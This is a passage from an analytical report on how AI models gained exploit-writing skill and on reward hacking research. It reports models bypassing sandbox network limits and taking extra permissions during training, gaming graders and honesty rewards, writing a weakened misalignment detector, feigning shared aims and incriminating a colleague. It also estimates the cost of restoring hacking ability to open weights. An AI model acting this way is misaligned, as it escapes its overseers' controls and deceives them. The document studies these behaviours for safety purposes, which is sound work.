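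Small improvements in reliability could explain the difference, as they can for long mathematics problems. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of its attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 97% it completes 74%. The number of steps is invented, but the results resemble the Firefox scores of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 (8.8%) and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely completed the exploit, as one would expect if the difficulty is in getting every step right.

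Anthropic's internal score of overall capability also rose faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the date chosen to separate the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to advances made by human researchers. It keeps those advances secret.

But general improvement doesn't explain why cybersecurity improved so much more than other abilities. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes the Mythos models' cyber ability as an outlier among their abilities. Tests that require a model to complete a long chain of steps may account for part of the gap, because they can exaggerate a general improvement. But Epoch AI's index also includes benchmarks that give credit for partial progress.

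If Anthropic's account is complete, developers can't easily control this ability, because limiting a model's skill at exploitation would also mean limiting its skill at programming. They could still anticipate the ability by tracking partial successes and repeated attempts, though they might not be able to predict which model would acquire it.

### Explanation two: practice on cyber tasks

Other observers suspect that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks. They are speculating without inside information, but cybersecurity is close to ideal for RLVR because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and open-source software offers an enormous variety of targets. Anthropic already had the tools and isolated environments (sandboxes) it used to train coding agents, as well as cyber tests from its safety reviews that it could have turned into training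 tasks.

The pattern of results fits too. When one skill improves far more than the others, it is usually because developers built environments for it, as they did for mathematics.

Anthropic had targeted part of the ability before. For Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, a small team worked on improving the model's ability to find and repair vulnerabilities and to test simulated computer systems for weaknesses. Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. It called the cyber skills of its earlier models by-products of building generally useful assistants.

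Anthropic hasn't said whether it used the same tasks for Mythos Preview. If it did, the model would have practiced finding flaws and proving that they were real, but the claim that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" these capabilities could still be true of exploitation, which would have transferred from closely related tasks. The word "explicitly" also allows a looser reading, that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview its standard training, possibly including some cyber tasks, at a larger scale and without adding anything special.

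Later system cards do not establish whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. The card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes training in terms as general as those in the Mythos Preview card, and its sections on training and cyber ability don't mention training on cyber tasks. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

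Anthropic has said more about its weaker models. It calls Sonnet 5 "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and says that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8. So Anthropic evidently had some kind of cyber training to withhold by the middle of 2026. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview received it, but Anthropic has notably made no similar statement about either Mythos model.

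If direct training caused the jump, Anthropic could steer the ability, and it could have measured pass rates on its own tasks and forecast at least the direction of the change. The jump would have surprised outsiders, who couldn't see the list of environments. Competitors could also catch up quickly, because they would need suitable tasks more than a larger model. In May 2026 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months, although general progress could also make that happen.

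### Explanation three: rewards for getting around restrictions

Mythos Preview may also have practised on its training environments. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to review several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut to the answer, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In about 0.2%, it gained more access within its environment than the task allowed, sometimes despite instructions not to.

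Even these small percentages can amount to many episodes in a large training run. An outside estimate that assumes 100 million rollouts gives about 10,000 successful attempts to get around the network restrictions. Anthropic hasn't published the actual number of rollouts. The assumption is reasonable, since Reflection used more than 100 million for Beam, but the estimate depends entirely on it.

| Assumed rollouts | Network restrictions bypassed (0.01%) | Bypass attempted (0.05%) | Extra access gained (0.2%) |
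|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 million | 50,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |

The percentages are also uncertain. If Anthropic reviewed 300,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.01% is only about 30 cases, and the reviewing model may have missed or mislabelled some.

If the model earned rewards in these episodes, RL would have reinforced whatever it did to get past the restriction. The effect could be strongest on tasks the model could not solve honestly, where a single successful shortcut would get all the credit. The person who made the estimate is about 70% confident that such rewards contributed to the model's cyber ability, and expects that Mythos Preview would have been noticeably weaker at cyber tasks if it had been trained in sturdier environments.

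The episodes may have been rewarded. Anthropic describes the network cases as reward hacking, which suggests they were, but it doesn't say whether it removed any of them before updating the model.

An Anthropic employee objected to describing the episodes as "hacking Anthropic". The model had reached the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to restrict access and had obtained extra permissions within its training environment, but as far as the employee knew, it had never broken out and run code on Anthropic's systems. The person who had used the phrase changed it, but replied that people had built those restrictions to contain the model and it had still broken them. The employee's distinction matters for judging how much the model could have learned, because getting around a badly configured restriction may take little skill and is very different from exploiting a browser.

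The model may also have used the same few methods repeatedly. Anthropic says the technique for reaching the internet matched one the model used in a later safety test. Ten thousand repetitions of one method would make a model more willing to break rules, but not much better at finding new ways to break them. Gaining extra access probably required more variety, since Anthropic could block any method it noticed. Even so, training environments are a narrow set of targets compared with operating systems and browsers.

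The low rate also counts against this explanation. Internet access would help with many tasks, so if the model was regularly rewarded for obtaining it, the behaviour would probably have spread. It may have stayed rare because few environments had a weakness, because Anthropic kept repairing them, or because the shortcuts often earned no reward. Anthropic published one rate for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether the behaviour became more or less common.

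Rewarded rule-breaking therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the jump on its own. If it did contribute, Anthropic's statement would be misleading, because the company would have trained the ability without targeting it. The transcripts would have contained warning signs that a list of the environments would not, and Anthropic could have reduced the ability by closing the gaps in its environments.

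### Evidence that would decide between them

All three causes could have contributed. Practice at programming and at finding flaws may have made the model able to exploit them, and being rewarded for a few thousand shortcuts may have made it more persistent. Anthropic could estimate how much each cause contributed without publishing any dangerous tasks.

The simplest disclosure would be a count of RL tasks by type, with separate figures for finding flaws, repairing them, exploiting them and attacking simulated networks. If there were no exploitation or network-attack tasks, that would rule out most versions of the direct-training explanation. Anthropic could also publish cyber and programming scores for a series of checkpoints, starting with the base model. Cyber scores that rose in step with programming scores would suggest general improvement, while a sharp rise when a batch of cyber tasks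 entered the training would suggest direct practice.

To assess rewarded rule-breaking, outsiders would need to know the rate of successful shortcuts in each phase of training, the share that earned a reward and the number of distinct methods. Anthropic could then train two copies of a smaller model from the same checkpoint, one with the episodes of rewarded rule-breaking and one without, and compare their cyber scores. This would be the most convincing test, but a smaller model might find fewer shortcuts and learn less from them.

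Anthropic has since done similar work on a different question. After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL training. It found that one of the faults behind the incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, had not become more common during RL. It also agreed to give the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and to employees, who are permitted to share confidential information. Investigating where Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from would require the same kinds of records and access.

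## Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving cyberattack training out

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits too dangerous to release widely, whether or not it had trained the model for it. Later in 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the same skill in other models by leaving cyber tasks out of their training. If developers can steer capability growth, those models should be worse at hacking than their other abilities would suggest.

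In July Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 two months earlier. It added that Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks because it had become more capable in general (full passage quoted in Willison, 2026). In October Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the model with a version trained on that material.

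### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards switched off and compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a model it had released to selected partners in June. One of the tests was OSS-Fuzz, a crash test with about 830 entry points that Anthropic had also run on Mythos Preview. Opus 5 caused a crash at 79.4% of the entry points and Mythos 5 at 80.0%. But Opus 5 gained complete control at only four, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

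The table adds results from the Firefox test and ExploitBench, on the same flaws that Mythos Preview faced. ExploitBench also counts how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit a model completes. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks on networks with monitoring and simulated employees. The last column gives Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's lead.

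| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the lead closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, steps completed | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
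| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at completing exploits. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 attempts and completed the exploit in 131 of them, or 60%. Mythos 5 completed 221 of 225, or 98%. Stopping too early doesn't fully explain Opus 5's lower rate, since telling it to continue whenever it stopped on ExploitBench raised its average only from 9.62 steps to 10.14.

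The OSS-Fuzz result of four successes against 13 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20 if each success were equally likely to come from either model. The Firefox test has many more successes, but a lot of them may depend on the same few flaws, as they did for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 also conflict. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 had caused crashes at 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz entry points. In Opus 4.8's own card, it gave 61.5% as the share where the model had failed. That means the model succeeded at 38.5%, which matches the Opus 5 card. Anthropic almost certainly reported the failure rate as the success rate in the Mythos 5 card. With the corrected figure, Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to cause a crash (76.7% against 38.5%), so its advantage at finding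 flaws was much larger than the figures in the Mythos 5 card suggested.

The UK's AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, even though cyberattack training was left out for Opus 5. An early version of Opus 5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5. On a newer network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so success probably depends more on working persistently through many machines than on writing a difficult exploit.

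### Other reasons for the gap

The comparison would be a good experiment if Mythos 5 were Opus 5 with cyber training added. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic has not said whether it was. The system card doesn't mention leaving cyber tasks out of Mythos 5's training, but that doesn't show they were included. The cyber section of Opus 4.8's card doesn't mention leaving them out either, and Anthropic later said it had done so for that model. If Mythos 5 had no cyber training, something else must explain why it writes better exploits than Opus 5.

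Model size is one possible explanation for the gap. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model comes close to the intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. The lower price suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed its size, architecture or training methods, as DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes only part of the gap to the missing training and suggests that some tasks need a very large model.

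The results for Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber tasks, show how much general ability matters. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced 99, and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench scenarios.

But Opus 5 is not much weaker than Mythos 5 overall. On Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, it did better at speeding up a piece of low-level code (449 times faster than the starting version, against 431 for Mythos 5) and at the harder of two tasks on speeding up language-model training (14.2 times against 8.4). It did worse at writing a compiler (80.9% against 85.3%) and at forecasting a series of numbers. The large gap in exploitation therefore looks specific to that skill, but Anthropic also judged Mythos 5 stronger in knowledge relevant to biological weapons, even though the two scored about the same on its automated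 tests. Mythos 5 may therefore have an advantage in several difficult specialist fields, only one of which Anthropic has said it left out of Opus 5's training.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic left out. Anthropic has not claimed to have removed text about hacking from pretraining, which is a separate step from avoiding cyber tasks. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws used in the Firefox test by then, so the model may have read about some of them.

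The missing training is a plausible reason for part of the gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how large a part.

### What general progress added

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 avoids the uncertainty about Mythos 5, since Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of both models' training. Within two months, the success rate on the Firefox test rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from two to 99. If Anthropic's account is right, general improvements were enough to produce these gains.

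This is strong evidence against the idea that an ability stays at the same level when developers stop training it. It also makes it more plausible that better programming produced much of Mythos Preview's skill, although it can't rule out direct practice.

Any delay in Opus 5's cyberattack abilities from leaving out cyber training was short on some tests. Opus 5 completed 70% of the ExploitBench steps, slightly more than the 69% completed by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced three and a half months earlier. Opus 5 was still behind on the Firefox test, scoring 52.4% to Mythos Preview's 70.8%.

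### Moonshot's comparison of two versions

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, an earlier model with 2.8 trillion weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes using much more computing power for post-training (the training after pretraining), which included RL across hundreds of subjects at once. Moonshot planned to publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware could run and change the model.

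The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security tasks in the RL mixture and security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage in which developers continue training on selected text before the main RL. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) also reports that the company removed cyber data from its training text and RL environments.

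Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came from broad coding data. That may be true of the mid-training text, but it fits the RL tasks less well, because somebody had put security tasks into the mixture, even if they were meant for defence. The ability was partly a by-product of general coding training and partly the result of practice on closely related tasks.

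Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

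If the data had not been removed, the score would have risen from 33 to 90.5, a gain of 57.5 points. Removing the data prevented 9.5 of those points, or about 17%, so the score still rose by 48 points.

This is a more direct test than Anthropic's because both versions came from the same base model. But it is only fair if the two versions had the same amount of other training. If the released version trained for longer, gains from the extra coding practice could have hidden some of the loss from removing security data.

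### How small was the effect?

The 9.5-point difference may understate the effect of the removal, since a score of 90.5% is close to the maximum. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference. The table shows success rates per attempt, calculated from the scores on the simplifying assumptions that every task is equally hard and that Moonshot also gave K3 three attempts.

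| Version | Solved within three attempts | Failed | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 67% | 12.5% |
| K3.1 Pro with security data | 90.5% | 9.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 43% |

By this measure, removing the data prevented about 12 points of a 42-point rise, or 28%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the exact share is uncertain, but most of the improvement still happened without the security data.

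The test may also be very small. If Moonshot counted each task as solved or unsolved, it would need at least 21 tasks to get both 90.5% and 81.0%. With exactly 21, one version would have solved 19 tasks, the other 17, and Kimi K3, at 33%, seven. The measured effect of the removal would then be two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from seven tasks to 17 would be much harder to explain by chance.

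Testing K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would show whether its large gain extends beyond Moonshot's own tasks. The US standards agency NIST had already evaluated Kimi K3 on this outside test. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Testing the version with the security data as well would show how much removing that data mattered.

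The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, may help explain K3's weakness at exploits. If K3 learned from American models that refuse to write exploits, it would have seen few of them in training. That omission would have been accidental, and the ability to write exploits still rose quickly once Moonshot increased the post-training.

Removing the security data evidently did not stop K3.1 Pro from becoming strong at coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. These scores are encouraging, but only a comparison with the version trained on the security data would show whether removing it weakened the model's coding.

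### Why the two results differ

Opus 5 was 36 percentage points behind Mythos 5 at writing Firefox exploits, while removing security data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points. Only the second figure compares two versions of the same model, so the larger first figure doesn't show that Anthropic's omission was more effective.

The tests also differ in task and scoring. Moonshot's gives the model a hint and counts success within three attempts. In the Firefox test, the model has to sort through many crashes to find a usable flaw, and every failed attempt lowers its score. Reliability therefore affects scores more on the Firefox test. If Moonshot had tested its two versions on the Firefox flaws, their scores might have differed more.

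Both cases nevertheless suggest that leaving out cyber tasks has a limited effect, because ordinary programming still exercises many of the same skills. The skills that suffer most should be those that other tasks rarely exercise. For Opus 5, the weakest point seems to be the last stage of an exploit, where the model turns partial control of a program into complete control.

Removing coding tasks that resemble security work, such as debugging memory errors, might suppress more of a model's cyberattack ability, but few companies would accept weaker programming skills in return. Leaving out training is therefore practical only for skills that a developer can separate from the ones it wants to sell.

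Moonshot's experience gives more reason to think that developers can foresee such abilities. The company measured the ability during training, saw it rise steadily, and responded before publishing the weights. An outsider comparing only the finished models would have seen a jump from 33% to 81%. However, Moonshot's account does not include a forecast made before training began.

### Training the ability back

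Besides omitting cyberattack training, Anthropic runs filters that watch conversations and block requests for exploits. With the filters on, Opus 4.8 scored zero on the Firefox test, and its score on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. These reductions are much larger than any from omission in either case. Users can find ways around filters, but filters let a developer keep a skill in the model and restrict who can use it.

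Outsiders can't change Opus 5's weights, so only Anthropic could add the missing training. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, others can add it too. Users can also run the model without any filter on their requests. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards had not blocked exploit development even before anyone tried to remove them. Leaving out cyberattack training is therefore more important for open models, but it is also easier to reverse.

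K3.1 Pro would be a good starting point for somebody who wanted to restore the ability. RL needs tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and K3.1 Pro solves most of Moonshot's exploit tasks within three attempts. The public benchmark ExploitGym could supply the training tasks. It now has 869 known flaws, each with the vulnerable code, an input that triggers the flaw and a secret string that the model can read only if its exploit works. At Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computing power per task, training on all of them would cost about $2.1 million. The real cost could be several times higher for a model with 2.8 trillion weights and attempts that last for hours. Most individual hackers couldn't afford that, but a government or a large criminal group could.

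Attackers might not need to retrain the released model. If every task in Moonshot's test were equally hard, giving the model five attempts instead of three would make up for the lost 9.5 points. Harder tasks would need more attempts, but an attacker can often keep trying, because one working exploit is enough.

Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It argues that open models also help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Under this policy, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot is willing to release rises as closed models improve.

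## Flawed graders: behaviour that environments teach by accident

Moonshot and Anthropic tried to hold back a skill by choosing which tasks a model practised. This gives a developer little control over how the model does the remaining tasks, because the training algorithm receives only the grader's score, with no direct information about the ability the developer has in mind.

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest prime divisor of any whole number, and the only test checks that the function returns 5 for 15. A function that always returns 5 will pass. It earns the same reward as a correct solution and takes less work to write. The builder meant to teach programming, but rewarding this function teaches the model to produce whatever output passes the test.

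The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become better at not cheating over the previous year.

### How a rare shortcut grows

RL can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has found it by chance, but finding it once may be enough. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that hosts RL training, deliberately planted a harmless shortcut. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus if a story contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word or the bonus.

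| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" has no connection with ancient forests, and at its starting rate of 0.16%, a batch of 128 stories had less than a one-in-five chance of containing it. Yet each rewarded appearance made the next one more likely, and by step 100 the word was in 47.7% of stories and still spreading. The starting rates are rough. They all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" had appeared only once. Even so, the word's rarity evidently delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

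Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that reward hacking depends not only on a badly specified reward, the usual explanation, but also on training dynamics, particularly how much the model can still gain by doing the task properly. In a second set of runs, the model wrote short texts under a list of formatting rules, with "silver" as the hidden word, and only the scoring of the rules changed.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
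|---|---|---|
| Every rule must be met | close to zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The GRPO formula shows why. Suppose the visible task makes up 90% of the reward and the hidden word 10%. If all eight attempts do the task perfectly and one also contains the word, that attempt scores 1.0 and the others 0.9. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as for the only correct solution among eight, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. While the model is still learning the task, however, differences in task reward can outweigh the reward for the word. If four attempts succeed at the task, four fail, and the word appears in one of the failures, that attempt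 scores 0.1 against an average of 0.46, so its advantage is −0.83 and the algorithm makes it less likely.

Impossible tasks are the worst case because no honest attempt earns a reward. This gives builders another reason, besides wasted computing power, to avoid tasks with a pass rate of zero.

A repair can make the problem worse. When Prime Intellect forbade the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model started using the word more readily, because the ban made the visible task harder and left the bonus for "silver" as the easiest reward to earn.

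These runs show how a shortcut spreads through training, but the word "silver" has no moral meaning. A model that learns to cheat might also change in other ways.

### The November 2025 experiment

Anthropic looked for such changes in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to CyberScoop, the paper came out on November 21, 2025, and its 21 researchers included members of Redwood Research. They started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it with RL in coding environments that had been used to train Claude and where those cheats worked.

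IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every test of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The tests were unrelated to the training tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that, without being trained to do so, considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. It also wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, again without being trained to, when the researchers asked for help with the code for their own study.

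IBTimes UK reported in a headline that the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time, but such a figure depends heavily on the question asked. After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

### Repeating it with open models

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so only cheating earned reward. Runs that learned to cheat eventually did so in nearly every attempt. Misalignment rose in these runs as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

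In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute reported more mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, which reliably learned to cheat but did not reliably become broadly misaligned. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs. In the last column's test, the model works as a trading assistant and can falsely incriminate a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role.

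| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Average misalignment | Incriminated the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | synthetic documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | synthetic documents | 6.3% | 25% |

Most of the misalignment came from this one test. The researchers counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking, because the original graders had mistaken smaller models' confused answers for bad intentions.

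Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that learning to cheat led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in a wide range of flawed coding environments without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat, and did so in some environments they had never seen. But their scores on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's paper stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Both models did, however, become broadly misaligned when the researchers used imitation instead of RL.

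Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that Anthropic's model learned from synthetic documents to treat cheating as a single trait with bad associations. Their own models had to learn many separate tricks, which may not have formed a character. A commenter suggested that Claude models have a more consistent personality, so a change in one setting carries over to others. Another commenter wrote that several earlier attempts to produce the effect with RL had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the effect is less common than published results suggest.

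Anthropic's result is real, but cheating at code does not automatically spread to other behaviour. Whether it does seems to depend on what the model already associates with cheating, which a list of its environments would not show.

### Skill and disposition

The experiments on mathematics, code and tool use tested whether practice on one task makes a model better at another. Reward hacking also depends on how a model tends to use its skills. A model may be skilled enough to find a weakness in a test, but its disposition determines whether it exploits that weakness when the instructions ask for an honest solution.

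EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their tendency to use them unasked. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B each found about 35% of the exploits in 13 unfamiliar categories when the prompt told them to look. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%, a difference that a test of ability alone would have missed.

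A model's disposition can also depend on the situation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude Opus-sized model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were vulnerable. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack, so the extra training probably caused the attacks.

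In tests with no obvious grader, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved. Unlike the 2025 model, it showed no sign of sabotaging research, and it did not pursue reward beyond the task. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) notes that its overall score in an automated alignment audit improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20 (lower is better). But its rate of hacking rose from 37% to 97% when tasks were impossible.

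Ordinary safety conversations contain neither a score nor a dishonest way to raise it, so a developer looking for this disposition would have to include tests in which the model can see both.

### Permission to cheat

In their 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they added a line to the prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The technique comes from work on supervised fine-tuning published earlier that autumn, including *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In the prime-divisor task, the prompt might say that the only goal is to pass the test, which makes a function that always returns 5 a reasonable response.

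The model still cheated, but The Decoder reports that permission to do so greatly reduced its misalignment on other tests. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is rewarded for doing something forbidden, but not when the same behaviour is allowed. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

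Outside evidence mostly supports the narrow claim that giving models permission to cheat stops misbehaviour from spreading. In Jose and Stastny's runs, models with permission to cheat were about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, but their models had little misalignment to remove.

Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same idea before RL, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but it then learned to cheat faster than before and became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

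The main objection to permitting cheating is that the model practises it throughout training. Kohonen argues that the method addresses the wrong problem, because it limits how far bad behaviour spreads but does little about the cheating itself. Permission also steers the model towards shortcuts it might otherwise have found late or never. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, and the model learned to cheat soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Kohonen points out that in Anthropic's experiment, a model trained with permission still cheated almost half the time when a later prompt told it not to.

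Studies differ widely on how much cheating remains. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses simple arithmetic puzzles, two models cheated almost all the time in training, but hardly ever after the researchers removed the line that had encouraged it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which uses coding tasks, cheating remained between 23% and 45%, depending on the prompt, and the model lost most of the accuracy that RL had added.

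Kohonen offers a reason for the difference. Permission works by tying the behaviour to a cue that is supposed to be absent in ordinary use. But programming work is full of things that resemble the training environments, such as test files and error messages, and any of them might serve as the cue. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found a similar problem with a related method. They taught a model that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a context marked by an invented word, but prompts that merely resembled that context brought some of the behaviour back.

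*Inoculation Prompting* warns that a developer has to know about the bad behaviour in advance to write a suitable prompt, and that in early experiments the protection sometimes weakened with longer training. Permitting the cheating could also give developers less reason to repair the environments that taught it, if the finished model looks well behaved.

The technique is still useful for flaws the developer misses, but it is a poor reason to leave known flaws unfixed.

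### Anthropic's repairs in 2026

Anthropic has found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on August 31, 2026, describes three interruptions to the company's training that year.

In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before either behaviour appeared.

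By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, a figure that includes broken tasks and faulty configurations as well as reward hacks. Mowshowitz treats the whole figure as the share with working reward hacks.

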